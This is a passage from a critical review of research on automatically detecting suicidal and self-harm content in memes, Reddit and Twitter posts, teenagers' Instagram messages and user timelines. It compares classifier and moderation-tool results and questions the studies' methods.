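The test mostly measured whether the classifier could recognize the topic, since r/memes forbids any mention of suicide. The researchers also reported accuracies of 74% to 84% on memes from Facebook, Instagram and X, but they trained a new classifier for each platform. Those results suggest that the same features are useful on other platforms, but don't show that a classifier trained on Reddit posts would work there.

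The study also looked at how people react to the memes. Software sorted 6,823 comments from r/SuicideMeme into 73 topics, and the researchers examined the 14 that dealt with memes or humour, about 1,400 comments in all. Most of these commenters laughed, thanked the poster or said the meme described their own life. In two small groups totalling 91 comments, people said they felt attacked or disliked recognising themselves in the meme.

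Chen, Robinson and Conway treat these as possible signs of distress, but "I feel attacked" is also a common online joke meaning that something is uncomfortably accurate, so their analysis has the same problem with ambiguity as the classifiers. The commenters had also chosen to visit the forum, and people upset by the memes have probably left. The researchers cite a smaller study that found a similar split, in which people with suicidal thoughts found such memes funny or soothing and people without suicidal thoughts reacted badly to them.

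### How severe is the meme?

FigSIM, which Chen and Robinson's group released in 2026, is a harder test using memes from the same forum. All the memes are about suicide, so a model has to identify how severe each one is, using levels adapted from the C-SSRS. The annotators also marked metaphors, puns and irony or sarcasm, and found at least one of these in 903 of the 1,049 memes. Their agreement on figurative type was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.65 for severity.

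Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 208 held-back memes. For severity, they merged the rare "death" label with "attempt", which left five categories. The researchers gave some models only the words, some only the image, and others both. The large commercial models also received written definitions and, in some runs, six labelled examples.

| Model | Macro-F1, severity | Macro-F1, figurative type |
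|---|---|---|
| Best model given only the words | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Best model given only the image | 0.268 | 0.555 |
| M3H, designed for mental health memes | 0.615 | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini, with examples | 0.674 | 0.636 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without examples | 0.625 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with examples | 0.716 | 0.638 |

Gemini's severity score is better than it looks, because it is probably close to the limit of what these labels can measure. Gemini gave the accepted label to 153 of the 208 memes (74%). The two human annotators agreed with each other on 72% before a third settled their disagreements, although the annotators had one more category to choose from than Gemini did.

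The scores for figurative language are less impressive. Irony or sarcasm was present in 169 of the 208 test memes, so a program that called every meme ironic would get an F1 of 0.90 for that label, while Claude got 0.87. Claude's advantage was in finding metaphors and puns, which such a program would miss. Because four-fifths of the memes are ironic, the collection is also a poor test of whether software can tell irony from sincerity.

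Chen and colleagues' main finding is that models tend to rate severe memes too low, especially figurative ones. In one example, annotators labeled a meme "planning" because it referred indirectly to a method, but the model labeled it "ideation". The pattern persisted when the figure of speech had been identified correctly. The researchers conclude that a model must both spot a metaphor and judge how serious a thought it expresses.

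This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Gemini made 55 errors, and the reported rates describe only those errors. Counting all the test memes gives a different picture:

| Test memes | Total | Wrong severity | Severity too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| With irony or sarcasm | 169 | 48 | 29 |
| Without it | 39 | 7 | 3 |
| With metaphor | 32 | 6 | 5 |
| Without it | 176 | 49 | 27 |

When Gemini misrated a metaphorical meme, it usually rated it too low (five times out of six), but it misrated metaphorical memes less often than others. Overall, it underrated 16% of memes with metaphors and 15% of those without. It underrated 17% of memes with irony and 8% of those without, but with so few memes that gap could easily be due to chance. Gemini's tendency to underrate severe memes also comes partly from the scale, because any mistake about a meme in the top category has to be too low.

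The researchers analysed the best model for each task, which was Claude for identifying the type of figurative language and Gemini for rating severity. The finding may therefore combine one model's recognition with another's rating, so it does not show that the same model recognised a figure of speech and then misjudged its seriousness.

The labels are limited because all the memes came from one forum with its own style of humour. Annotators also assumed that a meme was about the person posting it unless it indicated otherwise, although people often share memes made by others. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the labels as clinical judgements.

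### What moderation tools flag

Chen and colleagues also ran all 1,049 memes through three tools that developers use to screen content: one from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, and Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that anyone can download. The table gives the share of memes each tool flagged specifically for suicide or self-harm.

| Annotators' label | Memes | OpenAI | Azure | Llama Guard |
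|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 14% | 30% | 30% |
| Wish to be dead | 189 | 24% | 27% | 31% |
| Ideation | 339 | 48% | 62% | 39% |
| Planning | 163 | 50% | 56% | 51% |
| Attempt | 167 | 58% | 66% | 43% |
| Death | 30 | 50% | 63% | 33% |

OpenAI's tool distinguished the severity levels best, but it missed half of the memes labelled "planning". Azure's tool flagged more of the severe memes, but also twice as many of those labelled "none". Llama Guard's flag rate rose only from 30% for "none" to 39% for "ideation", so its flags are a poor guide to severity.

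These figures are not error rates, because nobody labelled the memes as harmful or harmless. A meme might break a platform's rules without expressing any suicidal thought, and a mild one about wanting to be dead might be acceptable. Moderation tools are mainly used to decide whether content is fit for other people to see, so a platform could hide a flagged meme without anyone checking on the person who posted it.

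Azure also gives each item a severity score from 0 to 7. Among memes that the annotators put at the same level, figurative ones tended to score lower. This comparison uses the whole collection instead of 55 errors, and it supports the idea that indirect expression lowers a tool's estimate. But only 146 memes had no figurative element, and they were spread over six levels.

### Casual phrases, emojis and coded wording

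A single post can contain both a joke and a serious statement. Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Scratch*, tried to separate them by marking phrases within posts. Their dataset, SHINES, has 5,206 posts, of which 4,206 came from Reddit and 1,000 were written by ChatGPT. Annotators decided whether each post was about self-harm (kappa 0.78 for agreement) and marked phrases as "casual mention" or "serious intent". An exaggerated complaint about a bad day at work would be a casual mention.

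The phrase labels add little information to the post labels. All 2,707 posts in the "non-self-harm" group have a casual phrase and none has a serious one. Of the 2,499 self-harm posts, 2,488 have a serious phrase and only 34 have a casual one. The collection therefore contains very few posts in which someone both jokes and discloses self-harm, although phrase labels would be most useful for those posts.

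"Serious intent" also has a looser meaning here than in the C-SSRS. In one example the researchers gave ChatGPT, the phrase marked as serious intent is about how long it has been since the writer last hurt themselves. It describes the past and expresses no resolve to do anything.

The second part of the project was a table of 100 emojis. It lists each emoji's usual meaning, its possible meaning in posts about self-harm, and its chance (low, medium or high) of accompanying a casual remark and a serious one. The laughing face with tears, for instance, is rated high for casual remarks and medium for serious ones, because people also use it to hide pain. Ghosh and colleagues added this information to the posts and trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to label each post and find the phrases at the same time.

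| What the model received | F1 for self-harm posts |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.74 |
| Instructions and a few examples | 0.79 |
| Training on post labels | 0.83 |
| Training on post labels and phrases | 0.84 |
| Training on post labels, with emoji meanings | 0.86 |
| Training on post labels and phrases, with emoji meanings | 0.88 |

The emoji meanings gave a larger gain than the phrases. But the researchers based the table partly on the posts they had collected, so it may reflect usage in those posts more than usage in general. Emojis alone were also a strong clue, since sequences of two appeared 2,032 times in self-harm posts and 116 times in the others. A classifier could improve by using such patterns without being able to tell a sarcastic emoji from a sincere one, and the researchers found little sarcastic use in their data.

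Ghosh and colleagues also describe a post about a return to self-harm that ended with hashtags about recovery. Llama labelled it correctly, but two models specialised for mental health labelled it "non-self-harm" and gave its hopeful language as the reason. Such language can mislead a classifier in the same way as humour.

Coded wording is even harder to interpret, because it is often meant to keep outsiders from understanding. The TikTok analysis found jokes about self-harm and suicidal thoughts that relied on symbols shared within a community. A fixed list of meanings soon goes out of date, because people change their symbols when outsiders or moderators learn them. A newer dataset, *VEILED-SH* (2026), focuses on indirect language about self-harm.

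### Sending the uncertain posts to a larger model

Large models cost more to run than small ones, so it makes sense to use them only on difficult posts. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* describes a system of this kind. A fine-tuned BERT model reads everything and settles short posts about which it is confident, 68% of the Reddit test posts. The rest go to a second stage, which comes in two versions:

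- In one, a large language model reads the post under three sets of instructions, one quick to suspect suicidal thoughts, one reluctant and one balanced. The three answers count as votes, and BERT breaks ties.
- In the other, a language model fills in a short form about the post, covering apparent intent, distress, any plan, any farewell and whether the wording is metaphorical. Simpler programs then combine the answers with BERT's estimate.

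The researchers reported an F1 of 0.98 on Reddit posts and 0.997 on "implicit" posts, which express suicidal thoughts indirectly. The Reddit posts came from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, a pairing that makes forum labels easy to predict. BERT alone scored 0.974.

The implicit set consists of 1,605 posts written by a language model, all of them suicidal, so a program that flagged everything would score a perfect 1. BERT alone missed about 185 of the posts and the voting version missed one, which shows that the second stage catches indirect statements that BERT misses. But the set contains no jokes or innocent metaphors, so the test doesn't measure whether the system wrongly flags them.

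### A joke taken for a crisis, or a crisis for a joke

The same study shows that a developer can easily trade one kind of error for the other by changing the instructions. When told to suspect suicide whenever in doubt, GPT-5 caught 99% of the implicit posts. On Reddit its recall was nearly perfect, but its F1 was only 0.71. Since the two forums contributed about equal numbers of posts, this implies that it flagged roughly four-fifths of the posts from r/teenagers. With the instructions that discouraged flagging, it flagged only about 15% of the r/teenagers posts but missed 44% of the implicit posts.

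Neither setting would suit a busy moderator. The tradeoff also depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did much better with the reluctant instructions, catching 98% of the implicit posts and flagging about 7% of those from r/teenagers.

Which error is worse depends on what happens after a post is flagged. Flagging a joke by mistake does little harm if the person is sent a helpline number, but much more if the police visit them. Deleting the post can also do harm, since many of the people who commented on suicide memes said the memes made them laugh or feel understood.

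A missed crisis can be far more serious than a false alarm, but how much of the harm the software causes depends on what would have happened without it. If nobody would otherwise have read the post, the person is no worse off. If moderators have stopped reading posts that the software marks as jokes, a friend's report or a worried moderator's second look may never happen. The size of the error also matters. A meme about planning suicide that a model rates as "ideation" may still reach a moderator, while one that it rates as "none" probably won't.

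Many posts are both jokes and disclosures, so a classifier that must choose between "joke" and "crisis" will get them wrong. It could correctly label the patient's remark about an acting award as humour, but a clinician would still want to ask about the crisis behind it. Labels could record a post's form separately from what it may disclose. Researchers working with Instagram messages have begun to do this by separating hyperbole from statements about oneself or someone else.

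## Tests on quotations, lyrics, news and other people's experiences

A post can contain alarming words that its author is only repeating. A bereaved sister may copy out her brother's last message, a charity may quote a despairing thought in order to answer it, and a newspaper may put a witness's words in a headline. Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The sentence "My cousin died by suicide" uses the word "suicide", while "The word 'suicide' has Latin roots" mentions it. People often leave out quotation marks online, so software has to infer from the rest of the text whether a word is used or mentioned.

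### Quoted hate speech and misinformation

The most direct experiment on this distinction used no posts about suicide. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied replies that dispute a hateful or false statement and often repeat part of it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation came partly from social media and partly from people recruited to write them. Across 1,826 pairs of statement and reply, the longest run of words that the two shared averaged 3.4 words.

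The researchers tested whether three OpenAI models could tell if a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. They also tested whether the same models and several older classifiers could tell if the text was itself hate speech or misinformation. Mislabeling a reply as hate speech in this second task could lead a platform to delete an argument against hate speech.

They then rewrote the prompt for GPT-4, which had the lowest average error rate. They defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful or false language does not make a text hateful or false, gave examples, and told the model to reason step by step.

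| GPT-4's results | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies mistaken for genuine use of the harmful words | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Genuine uses mistaken for mention | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Replies flagged as harmful, original prompt | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Replies flagged as harmful, new prompt | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Genuinely harmful statements flagged, original prompt | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Genuinely harmful statements flagged, new prompt | 77.6% | 89.6% |

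GPT-4 misjudged more than a fifth of the replies to misinformation in the first task but flagged only a tenth of them in the second, perhaps because it could often tell that a reply disagreed with the words it repeated. It flagged 15.8% of the replies that it had mistaken for genuine use and 4.5% of the others, but this difference could just mean that some replies are hard to interpret in any task. The new prompt is better evidence that the distinction itself matters, since it cut false alarms by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation. Some of that improvement may come from the step-by-step reasoning, which Gligorić and colleagues did not test without the definition.

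Quotation marks did not help GPT-4, which wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained them and 10% of those that did not. The marks may not have caused the errors, though. Judging by the percentages, only about 20 replies had quotation marks, and the researchers think people tend to quote word for word when the language is especially severe.

It is unclear how well the method would work for posts about suicide. The new prompt lowered the share of genuinely harmful statements that GPT-4 caught by 2.4 percentage points. In a suicide classifier, the same loss would mean missing 24 more of every 1,000 genuine disclosures. Every mention in the experiment also came from someone who disputed the words, which is a strong clue that the words aren't the poster's own. That clue would usually be missing when a fan posts a lyric or someone passes on a friend's text message.

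Newer models still have trouble when the same words can be harmful or harmless. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems, including GPT-4o, on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups also use among themselves with pride. Here the meaning depends more on who is speaking than on whether the words are quoted. The systems agreed poorly with annotators from those communities, with kappas between -0.10 and 0.30. Adding definitions to the prompt raised the F1 of four systems and lowered it for two.

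One system, Google's ShieldGemma, improved mostly by becoming more lenient. Its estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for friendly uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones. Telling a suicide classifier that quotations are harmless might also make it more lenient towards real disclosures. The best models of 2026 are well ahead of those in this test and may respond better to definitions.

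### News, memorials and campaigns

Tests on suicide posts began with simpler software. *Machine classification and analysis of suicide-related communication on Twitter* (Burnap, Colombo and Scourfield, 2015) was an early attempt to separate suicidal tweets from other tweets about suicide. The 2017 version gives detailed results for seven categories. Its classifier combined several standard methods that relied on words, grammar and emotional vocabulary. The team trained it on nine-tenths of the tweets, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tenth.

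| Annotators' category | Tweets | F1 | Labelled "possible suicidal intent" by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal intent | 78 | 0.69 | 58 |
| Flippant use | 177 | 0.77 | 11 |
| News of a suicide | 104 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Memorial or condolence | 36 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Information or support | 35 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Campaigning | 28 | 0.63 | 0 |
| None of these | 143 | 0.69 | 20 |

In this test, the classifier never confused suicidal intent with news, support or campaigning, in either direction. It had far more trouble with jokes, labelling 15 of the 20 suicidal tweets it missed as "flippant" and the other five as "none of these".

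The way the team collected the tweets probably made news easy to recognise. A fifth of the tweets came from the search for names of the dead rather than the list of 62 suicidal phrases. The team deleted the names but gave the classifier the phrases as clues. A news report that quoted a suicidal message in full would have been a harder test. The table also covers only 601 of the dataset's 816 tweets.

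Burnap and colleagues later applied the classifier to a year of tweets. Annotators checked a sample of 2,000, and at least three out of four agreed on the category for only 1,121. Of the 170 they considered suicidal, the classifier found 111, a recall of 65%. The researchers describe this as almost the same as the first result, but they seem to have compared it with the earlier precision of 64%. The earlier recall was 74%, so recall had dropped.

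In August 2014, when the actor Robin Williams died by suicide, the daily counts of tweets that a classifier labelled as news, memorials and suicidal intent all rose together. The counts don't show whether some of the people posting were in distress or the classifier mislabelled tributes.

"Information or support" was the hardest category for this classifier, and supportive messages can still confuse newer models. *Moderating Harm*, a 2025 test of cyberbullying detection on YouTube comments, found that GPT's false alarms often involved emotional or mental health language. Gemini often flagged comments that urged someone to look after themselves. However, only 12 of the 5,080 comments were considered harmless by human reviewers but flagged by all three models (GPT, Gemini and Claude).

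### Recovery stories and other people's crises

Metzler and colleagues, who separated stories of coping from stories of suffering, also distinguished tweets that call for prevention from tweets that only raise awareness of the problem. They labelled 3,202 tweets, but some of their 12 categories were too small to train on, so the models learned six. These are the results for BERT on 641 held-back tweets:

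| Category | Tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts and attempts | 57 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Coping | 42 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Awareness | 63 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prevention | 91 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Reports of suicides | 103 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant | 285 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

BERT did best on public messages such as helpline advertisements, which tend to use standard wording. It did worst on personal accounts of suicidal thoughts, missing more than half of them, though this category matters most for finding someone in danger. The category also includes accounts of other people's suicidal thoughts, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether the poster was the person at risk. Models that read teenagers' private messages also make errors on stories about someone else.

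In a separate set of 750 tweets, BERT labelled 13 of 108 suicidal tweets as coping and 17 of 110 coping tweets as suicidal. The researchers reread these and found that two of the 13 were clear errors, compared with 12 of the 17. Many of the ambiguous tweets described past suicidal thoughts and implied that the crisis was over. BERT also labelled as suicidal 13 of the 40 tweets that were not serious or were unclear. Two of these tweets contained song lyrics or band names.

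A simpler task was to separate tweets about actual suicide from those that used the word in another sense, such as "political suicide". BERT classified 88% of tweets correctly. In the set of 750, however, two human coders agreed on the distinction with a kappa of only 0.44. Metzler and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling whether a tweet is serious. The sample probably also lowered kappa, because they had chosen tweets that BERT had classified as relevant. Few of these used the word in another sense, and kappa is often low when one category is rare.

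The team then ran BERT on 7.15 million tweets, including retweets, and looked at the three days with the largest peaks in the suicidal category. A sarcastic tweet about someone else's suicidal plans, retweeted 4,000 times, caused one peak. A story of recovery, retweeted 2,200 times, caused another. Only the third came from a clear account of the writer's own suicidal thoughts. When retweets are counted, one misread post can add thousands of apparent disclosures.

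The scores are out of date. The two projects used tweets from 2013 to 2020 and models much weaker than those available in 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer errors on recovery stories, but they would still have to sort the same ambiguous tweets into the same merged categories.

### Deleting the ambiguous words

Chiroma and Haig, in *Disambiguation of features for improving target class detection from social media text*, tried to remove the ambiguity before training. They used tweets from the Cardiff team's project, 159 of them suicidal and 905 not. If a word $w$ appears $n_S$ times in suicidal tweets and $n_O$ times in the others, its score is

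$$d(w) = \frac{|n_S - n_O|}{n_S + n_O}$$

A word that appears 30 times in suicidal tweets and 10 times in others scores 0.5, the threshold for calling it a suicidal word. The program then deletes it from the other tweets. It also deletes words typical of the other tweets from suicidal tweets. When single words are inconclusive, it tries two-word and three-word phrases.

The F1 for suicidal tweets rose in most of the 40 comparisons. With one common method, a random forest trained on individual words, it rose from 0.70 to 0.93. But the researchers edited all the tweets according to their labels before dividing them into training and test sets. If an annotator had labelled a tweet about a helpline "other", its suicidal words could be missing by the time it reached the test. Nobody could edit a new tweet this way without knowing its label. The editing also deletes many of the quoted and borrowed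 words that make the task difficult, without determining what they mean in a sentence, so the high scores are weak evidence that software can tell use from mention.

### Harm to readers

The difference between use and mention matters less when the aim is to protect readers. A detailed description of a suicide method can be dangerous even if the person posting it quotes it in horror. *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* (Park, Baik and colleagues, 2026) classified Korean posts by their likely effect on readers. Medical experts sorted 452 posts, chosen from 43,244, into five levels: illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless, and unrelated to suicide. The kappa for agreement was 0.77.

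The corpus puts prevention messages and neutral information in the same "harmless" level and has no separate level for news. A news report would presumably be labelled harmless or harmful depending on what it describes. The corpus can be used to test whether software avoids flagging prevention material as harmful, but not whether it recognises news.

GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.77 at separating illegal and harmful posts from the rest. The F1 of an older model, GPT-3.5, rose from 0.38 when the prompt only named the levels to 0.59 when it fully described the levels and their 25 subcategories. A shorter prompt that described the levels but not the subcategories lowered recall from 66% to 58%.

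A good score here does not show that a model can judge the author's state. Someone selling dangerous goods may have no suicidal thoughts, and a person in crisis may write something that harms nobody. The levels also lead to different actions from those a clinician would take. Park and colleagues propose reporting illegal posts to the police and asking websites to remove harmful ones, neither of which offers the author help.

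### Lyrics and quotations as a sign of mood

Researchers who study depression on social media often discard material that users didn't write themselves, assuming it reveals little about their feelings. Chen, Magdy and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *It's Not Just About Sad Songs*, using 93,378 Facebook posts that 781 adults shared in the year before they completed the CES-D, a 20-item questionnaire about symptoms of depression. With a cut-off of 22 out of 60, they classed 478 people as having high symptoms and 303 as having low symptoms.

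To find quotations, the researchers searched Google for each post and measured how closely the results matched it. They treated a match as a lyric if enough of the results contained the word "lyric". On a small test set, their program's F1 was 0.80 for lyrics and 0.89 for other quotations. It found 3,722 quotations, including 1,488 lyrics.

People with high symptoms shared an average of 5.6 quotations each, compared with 3.5 for people with low symptoms. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison doesn't account for how much each person posted overall. In the high-symptom group, 41% of people posted at least one quotation, and 35% did in the low-symptom group, a difference that could be due to chance.

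Negative lyrics did not explain the difference. They made up 24% of the lyrics shared by people with high symptoms and 27% of those shared by people with low symptoms. Many lyrics in both groups were about lost love or standing up for oneself. The researchers also conclude from a regression that people with more symptoms post a larger share of lyrics. But the published coefficient is negative, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, so the simple averages are safer evidence.

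Discarding quotations can therefore make sense for detecting intent but not for estimating mood. A lyric about wanting to die is poor evidence that the person who posted it intends to act, and a classifier that treats it as a statement of intent raises a false alarm. A habit of sharing lyrics and quotations over a year may still give a little information about mood, whether or not the words are sad. The link is much too weak to identify anyone, since 65% of those who had shared at least one quotation had high symptoms, compared with 61% of the whole sample.

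## Experiments that add the conversation, the user's history or peers' replies

Someone who gets a worrying message from a friend usually judges it by the earlier conversation, other people's replies and how the friend normally talks. Researchers can measure how much this context helps software by running the same task on the post alone and then with the context added. The few who have done so found mostly modest gains, and in several experiments the extra text made the results worse.

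### Private messages between teenagers

The most direct test comes from Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*. They used private Instagram messages donated by people in the United States aged 13 to 21. Every donor had been in at least two conversations that made them or someone else feel unsafe, so they were not typical teenagers. An earlier team had found 1,224 conversations involving self-harm or suicide, from 151 donors, and divided them into 2,019 exchanges, each on one topic. The team put every exchange into one of three categories:

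- self-disclosure, where someone describes their own self-harm or suicidal thoughts;
- other people's experiences;
- hyperbole, meaning jokes and exaggeration.

The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation involved self-harm or suicide at all (kappa 0.76). Nobody measured their agreement on the three categories, which is the harder judgement.

Qadir and colleagues first trained classifiers to separate messages about self-harm or suicide from other messages. The best was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with an accuracy of 99%. When the researchers removed the telltale keywords, accuracy fell to 88%. Neither figure measures whether a classifier can tell what the sender meant, because flagging a joke about suicide counts as correct.

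The three-way task does test whether adding the conversation helps. The researchers trained one DistilBERT model on single messages and another on whole exchanges, typically 15 to 20 messages long. Overall accuracy was 89% with single messages and 91% with whole exchanges.

| Category | Recall, single message | Recall, whole exchange | Precision, single message | Precision, whole exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
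| Self-disclosure | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Others' experiences | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hyperbole | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Context helped the model most in identifying whose experience a message was about. It helped less with self-disclosures, and the model still missed about one in five of them. The paper reports an improvement on every measure, but precision for self-disclosures and recall for hyperbole both fell. The overall gain of two percentage points could also be due to chance, since it amounts to only about eight exchanges if the test set was a fifth of the 2,019.

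The paper contradicts itself on the size of two categories. Its text gives 1,262 self-disclosures and 498 hyperbolic exchanges, and a table gives the same numbers the other way round. The scores suggest that the table is right. Accuracy equals the recall of each category weighted by that category's share of the exchanges, so with the table's sizes it should be

$$0.625 \times 0.94 + 0.128 \times 0.95 + 0.247 \times 0.79 \approx 0.90$$

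The sizes in the text would give about 0.85, which is further from the reported 0.91, so hyperbole was probably the largest category by far. If so, a program that labelled everything as hyperbole would have been right 62.5% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the test was fair. To get more training material, the researchers reworded copies of the exchanges, for instance by substituting synonyms or translating the text into German and back. According to one passage, they enlarged the training set this way, but the table shows the whole collection growing from 2,019 to 4,106. If they made the copies before splitting the data into training and test sets, the model may have trained on one version of an exchange and been tested on another. The paper lists 83 errors, which is 10% of a fifth of 4,106 but 21% of a fifth of 2,019. This hints that the test set included copies, though the 83 may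 combine errors from both models.

### What a friend's reply adds

Replies helped because the other person in the conversation had often already interpreted the message. In one exchange, a participant wrote of wanting to die, and the friend reacted with alarm and pleaded with them not to do it. The model that read only the participant's message labelled it hyperbole, while the model that read the whole exchange labelled it a self-disclosure. In another, a message seemed to be about an injury, but the friend was laughing and the red stain turned out to be food. In a third, a message that looked like a personal disclosure was part of a conversation about the death of someone they knew.

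Software also scored each exchange for empathy, which gave further evidence. Of the five language scores the researchers compared, empathy differed most between the three categories and was especially high in self-disclosures. In one example, the sender apologises for a way of coping, and the friend gently suggests looking for a safer one.

A reply shows only how a friend understood the message, which can be wrong. If the friend laughs off a sincere disclosure, the reply pushes the classifier towards reading it as hyperbole. Replies also take time to arrive and can't help with a message that nobody has answered, and people with no one to answer them may be in more danger.

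The most common error was labelling a self-disclosure as hyperbole, which accounted for 39 of the 83 errors. The reverse error occurred 15 times. A model trained mostly on hyperbole would tend to make the first error more often. However, the self-disclosure label may be doubtful in some of the 39 cases. In the paper's example, an exchange of dark jokes ends with the participant admitting to having got nothing done because of the internet, which reads more like banter than a disclosure.

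Facts about the sender can also count as context. Male participants used hyperbole more often than expected, and those who identified as nonbinary or preferred not to give their gender disclosed their own experiences more often, though only 30 of the 151 participants were male. But a classifier that learned these patterns might be more likely to misclassify a boy's disclosure as a joke.

### Earlier posts and the people around a user

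Qadir and colleagues examined what a message meant, while two other studies tested whether a person's ordinary activity could predict that they would later post about suicide.

Shimgekar and colleagues compared 500 Reddit users who went on to post in r/SuicideWatch with 500 who had never taken part in a mental health forum. For the first group, they gave the model only what each user had written before that post. Two psychologists read the earlier posts of 150 of these users and found no explicit suicidal content in 87% of cases.

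The researchers also looked for each user's "neighbours". They mapped who had commented on whose posts, up to three steps away from the user, and picked the ten people with the most central positions in that network. They then gave the same type of model different combinations of text:

| Text given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| User's own posts | 0.84 |
| User's posts and comments | 0.78 |
| User's posts and comments, and other people's comments to the user | 0.76 |
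| Top neighbours' posts only | 0.82 |
| User's posts and top neighbours' posts | 0.90 |
| User's posts and lowest-ranked neighbours' posts | 0.73 |
| User's posts and posts by random non-neighbours | 0.68 |
| All of the user's text, comments received and top neighbours' posts | 0.64 |

Adding the top neighbours' posts raised F1 from 0.84 to 0.90, and every other addition lowered it. Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text dilutes the signal. The model's 512-token limit may also have contributed to the lower scores, since comments and replies could have pushed some of the user's own posts out of the input.

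The neighbours' posts alone reached a surprising 0.82, probably because they reveal which parts of Reddit a person spends time in. Mental health and life struggles made up 24% of the topics in posts by the neighbours of future SuicideWatch users, compared with 12% for the neighbours of the others. Since the comparison group had never joined a mental health forum, the model could do well by recognising that social setting. A harder and more useful test would be to identify which members of a depression forum were becoming suicidal.

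The setting of *Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) is closer to that test. The study used the forum of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch service where people aged 12 to 18 discuss their problems. A fine-tuned language model first searched the whole forum for posts expressing suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It found 284 users who had written such a post after other activity on the forum, and 7,256 users who had written none. A second model, EARLY-SIB, then used up to 30 earlier posts and replies per user to classify users into the two groups.

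The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, for which guessing scores 0.5. With only the user's latest post or reply, EARLY-SIB scored 0.65. The score rose as the researchers added older posts and replies, and levelled off at about 0.72 from roughly 15 onwards. Half of the users had written three times or fewer, and only the top 14% had written 15 or more.

Other people's text added little in this study. When a user was replying to someone, balanced accuracy was 0.72 with the post they were answering included and 0.73 without it. The titles and tags of the discussions a user had joined were informative, though, and a model given nothing else scored about 0.70.

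The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether other people's posts help, but this may be because the platforms differ. Most of Reddit has nothing to do with mental health, so the people a user interacts with there reveal a lot about that user. On a forum where nearly everyone is discussing a problem, the surrounding posts distinguish users less well, and a user's choice of topic is more informative.

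Like Shimgekar and colleagues, Blum and colleagues could predict only what people would post, so anyone who kept suicidal thoughts to themselves counted as negative. The Dutch labels also came from a classifier, whose F1 was 0.96 overall but 0.88 on posts that mentioned suicide without expressing suicidal thoughts.

### Following a person's changes over time

Earlier posts can also help a reader judge whether someone is getting better or worse. The CLPsych workshop has made this the subject of its recent competitions. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 40 timelines, each a series of posts by one Reddit user, with 30 for training and 10 for testing. Two master's students in clinical psychology marked passages that showed helpful ("adaptive") or harmful ("maladaptive") ways of feeling, thinking and behaving. They also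 scored the writer's well-being at each post from 1 to 10, taking the earlier posts into account. The task also asked for written summaries of the timelines, which could eventually help clinicians.

The organisers ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on each post alone and on each post with four recent ones. The added posts raised its recall of the marked passages from 0.36 to 0.50, partly because it quoted more text. But on a version of the measure that penalises excess length, its score fell from 0.34 to 0.26. Another model, BART, which the organisers fine-tuned for the task, did worse on both measures when it was given five posts.

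Context also made Llama's well-being scores slightly worse overall, raising the average squared error from 4.22 to 4.46. The error rose from 3.20 to 7.06 for people who were functioning well but fell from 4.67 to 1.67 for those with serious difficulties. The model probably gave everyone lower scores when given more posts, because the timelines came from mental health forums, where almost any five posts would contain something worrying. A clinical tool that behaved this way would catch more people in trouble but would also keep treating those who had recovered as unwell.

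The organisers suggest instead that methods that modelled time did poorly because the well-being scores seldom changed much from post to post. The posts were also a median of nearly three days apart, whereas strong suicidal intent often passes within hours. All of these comparisons are uncertain because the test set had only 94 posts from 10 people.

The 2026 competition tested more directly whether systems could detect change. The task was to find "moments of change", which can be abrupt switches or gradual escalations (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*). *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came fourth. Three language models first labelled the psychological content of each post, and simpler classifiers then looked for changes across a window of neighbouring posts. The system's macro-F1 was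 0.572, the same as one of the organisers' baselines, a model designed for sequences of posts over time. A baseline that only prompted Llama scored 0.272. Results varied a good deal between teams. *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026) reports a system that beat almost all the baselines but scored far below the best result.

Escalations were easier to find than switches. The team's F1 for escalations rose from 0.585 to 0.714 in its last submission, which it credits partly to letting the classifier see posts that came after the one it was classifying. Using later posts is reasonable for research on how moods develop, but software monitoring someone in real time wouldn't have them, so the higher score overstates how well it would detect escalations. The team used only the current and earlier posts to find switches, the sudden changes most like a suicidal crisis.

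### Past or present self-harm

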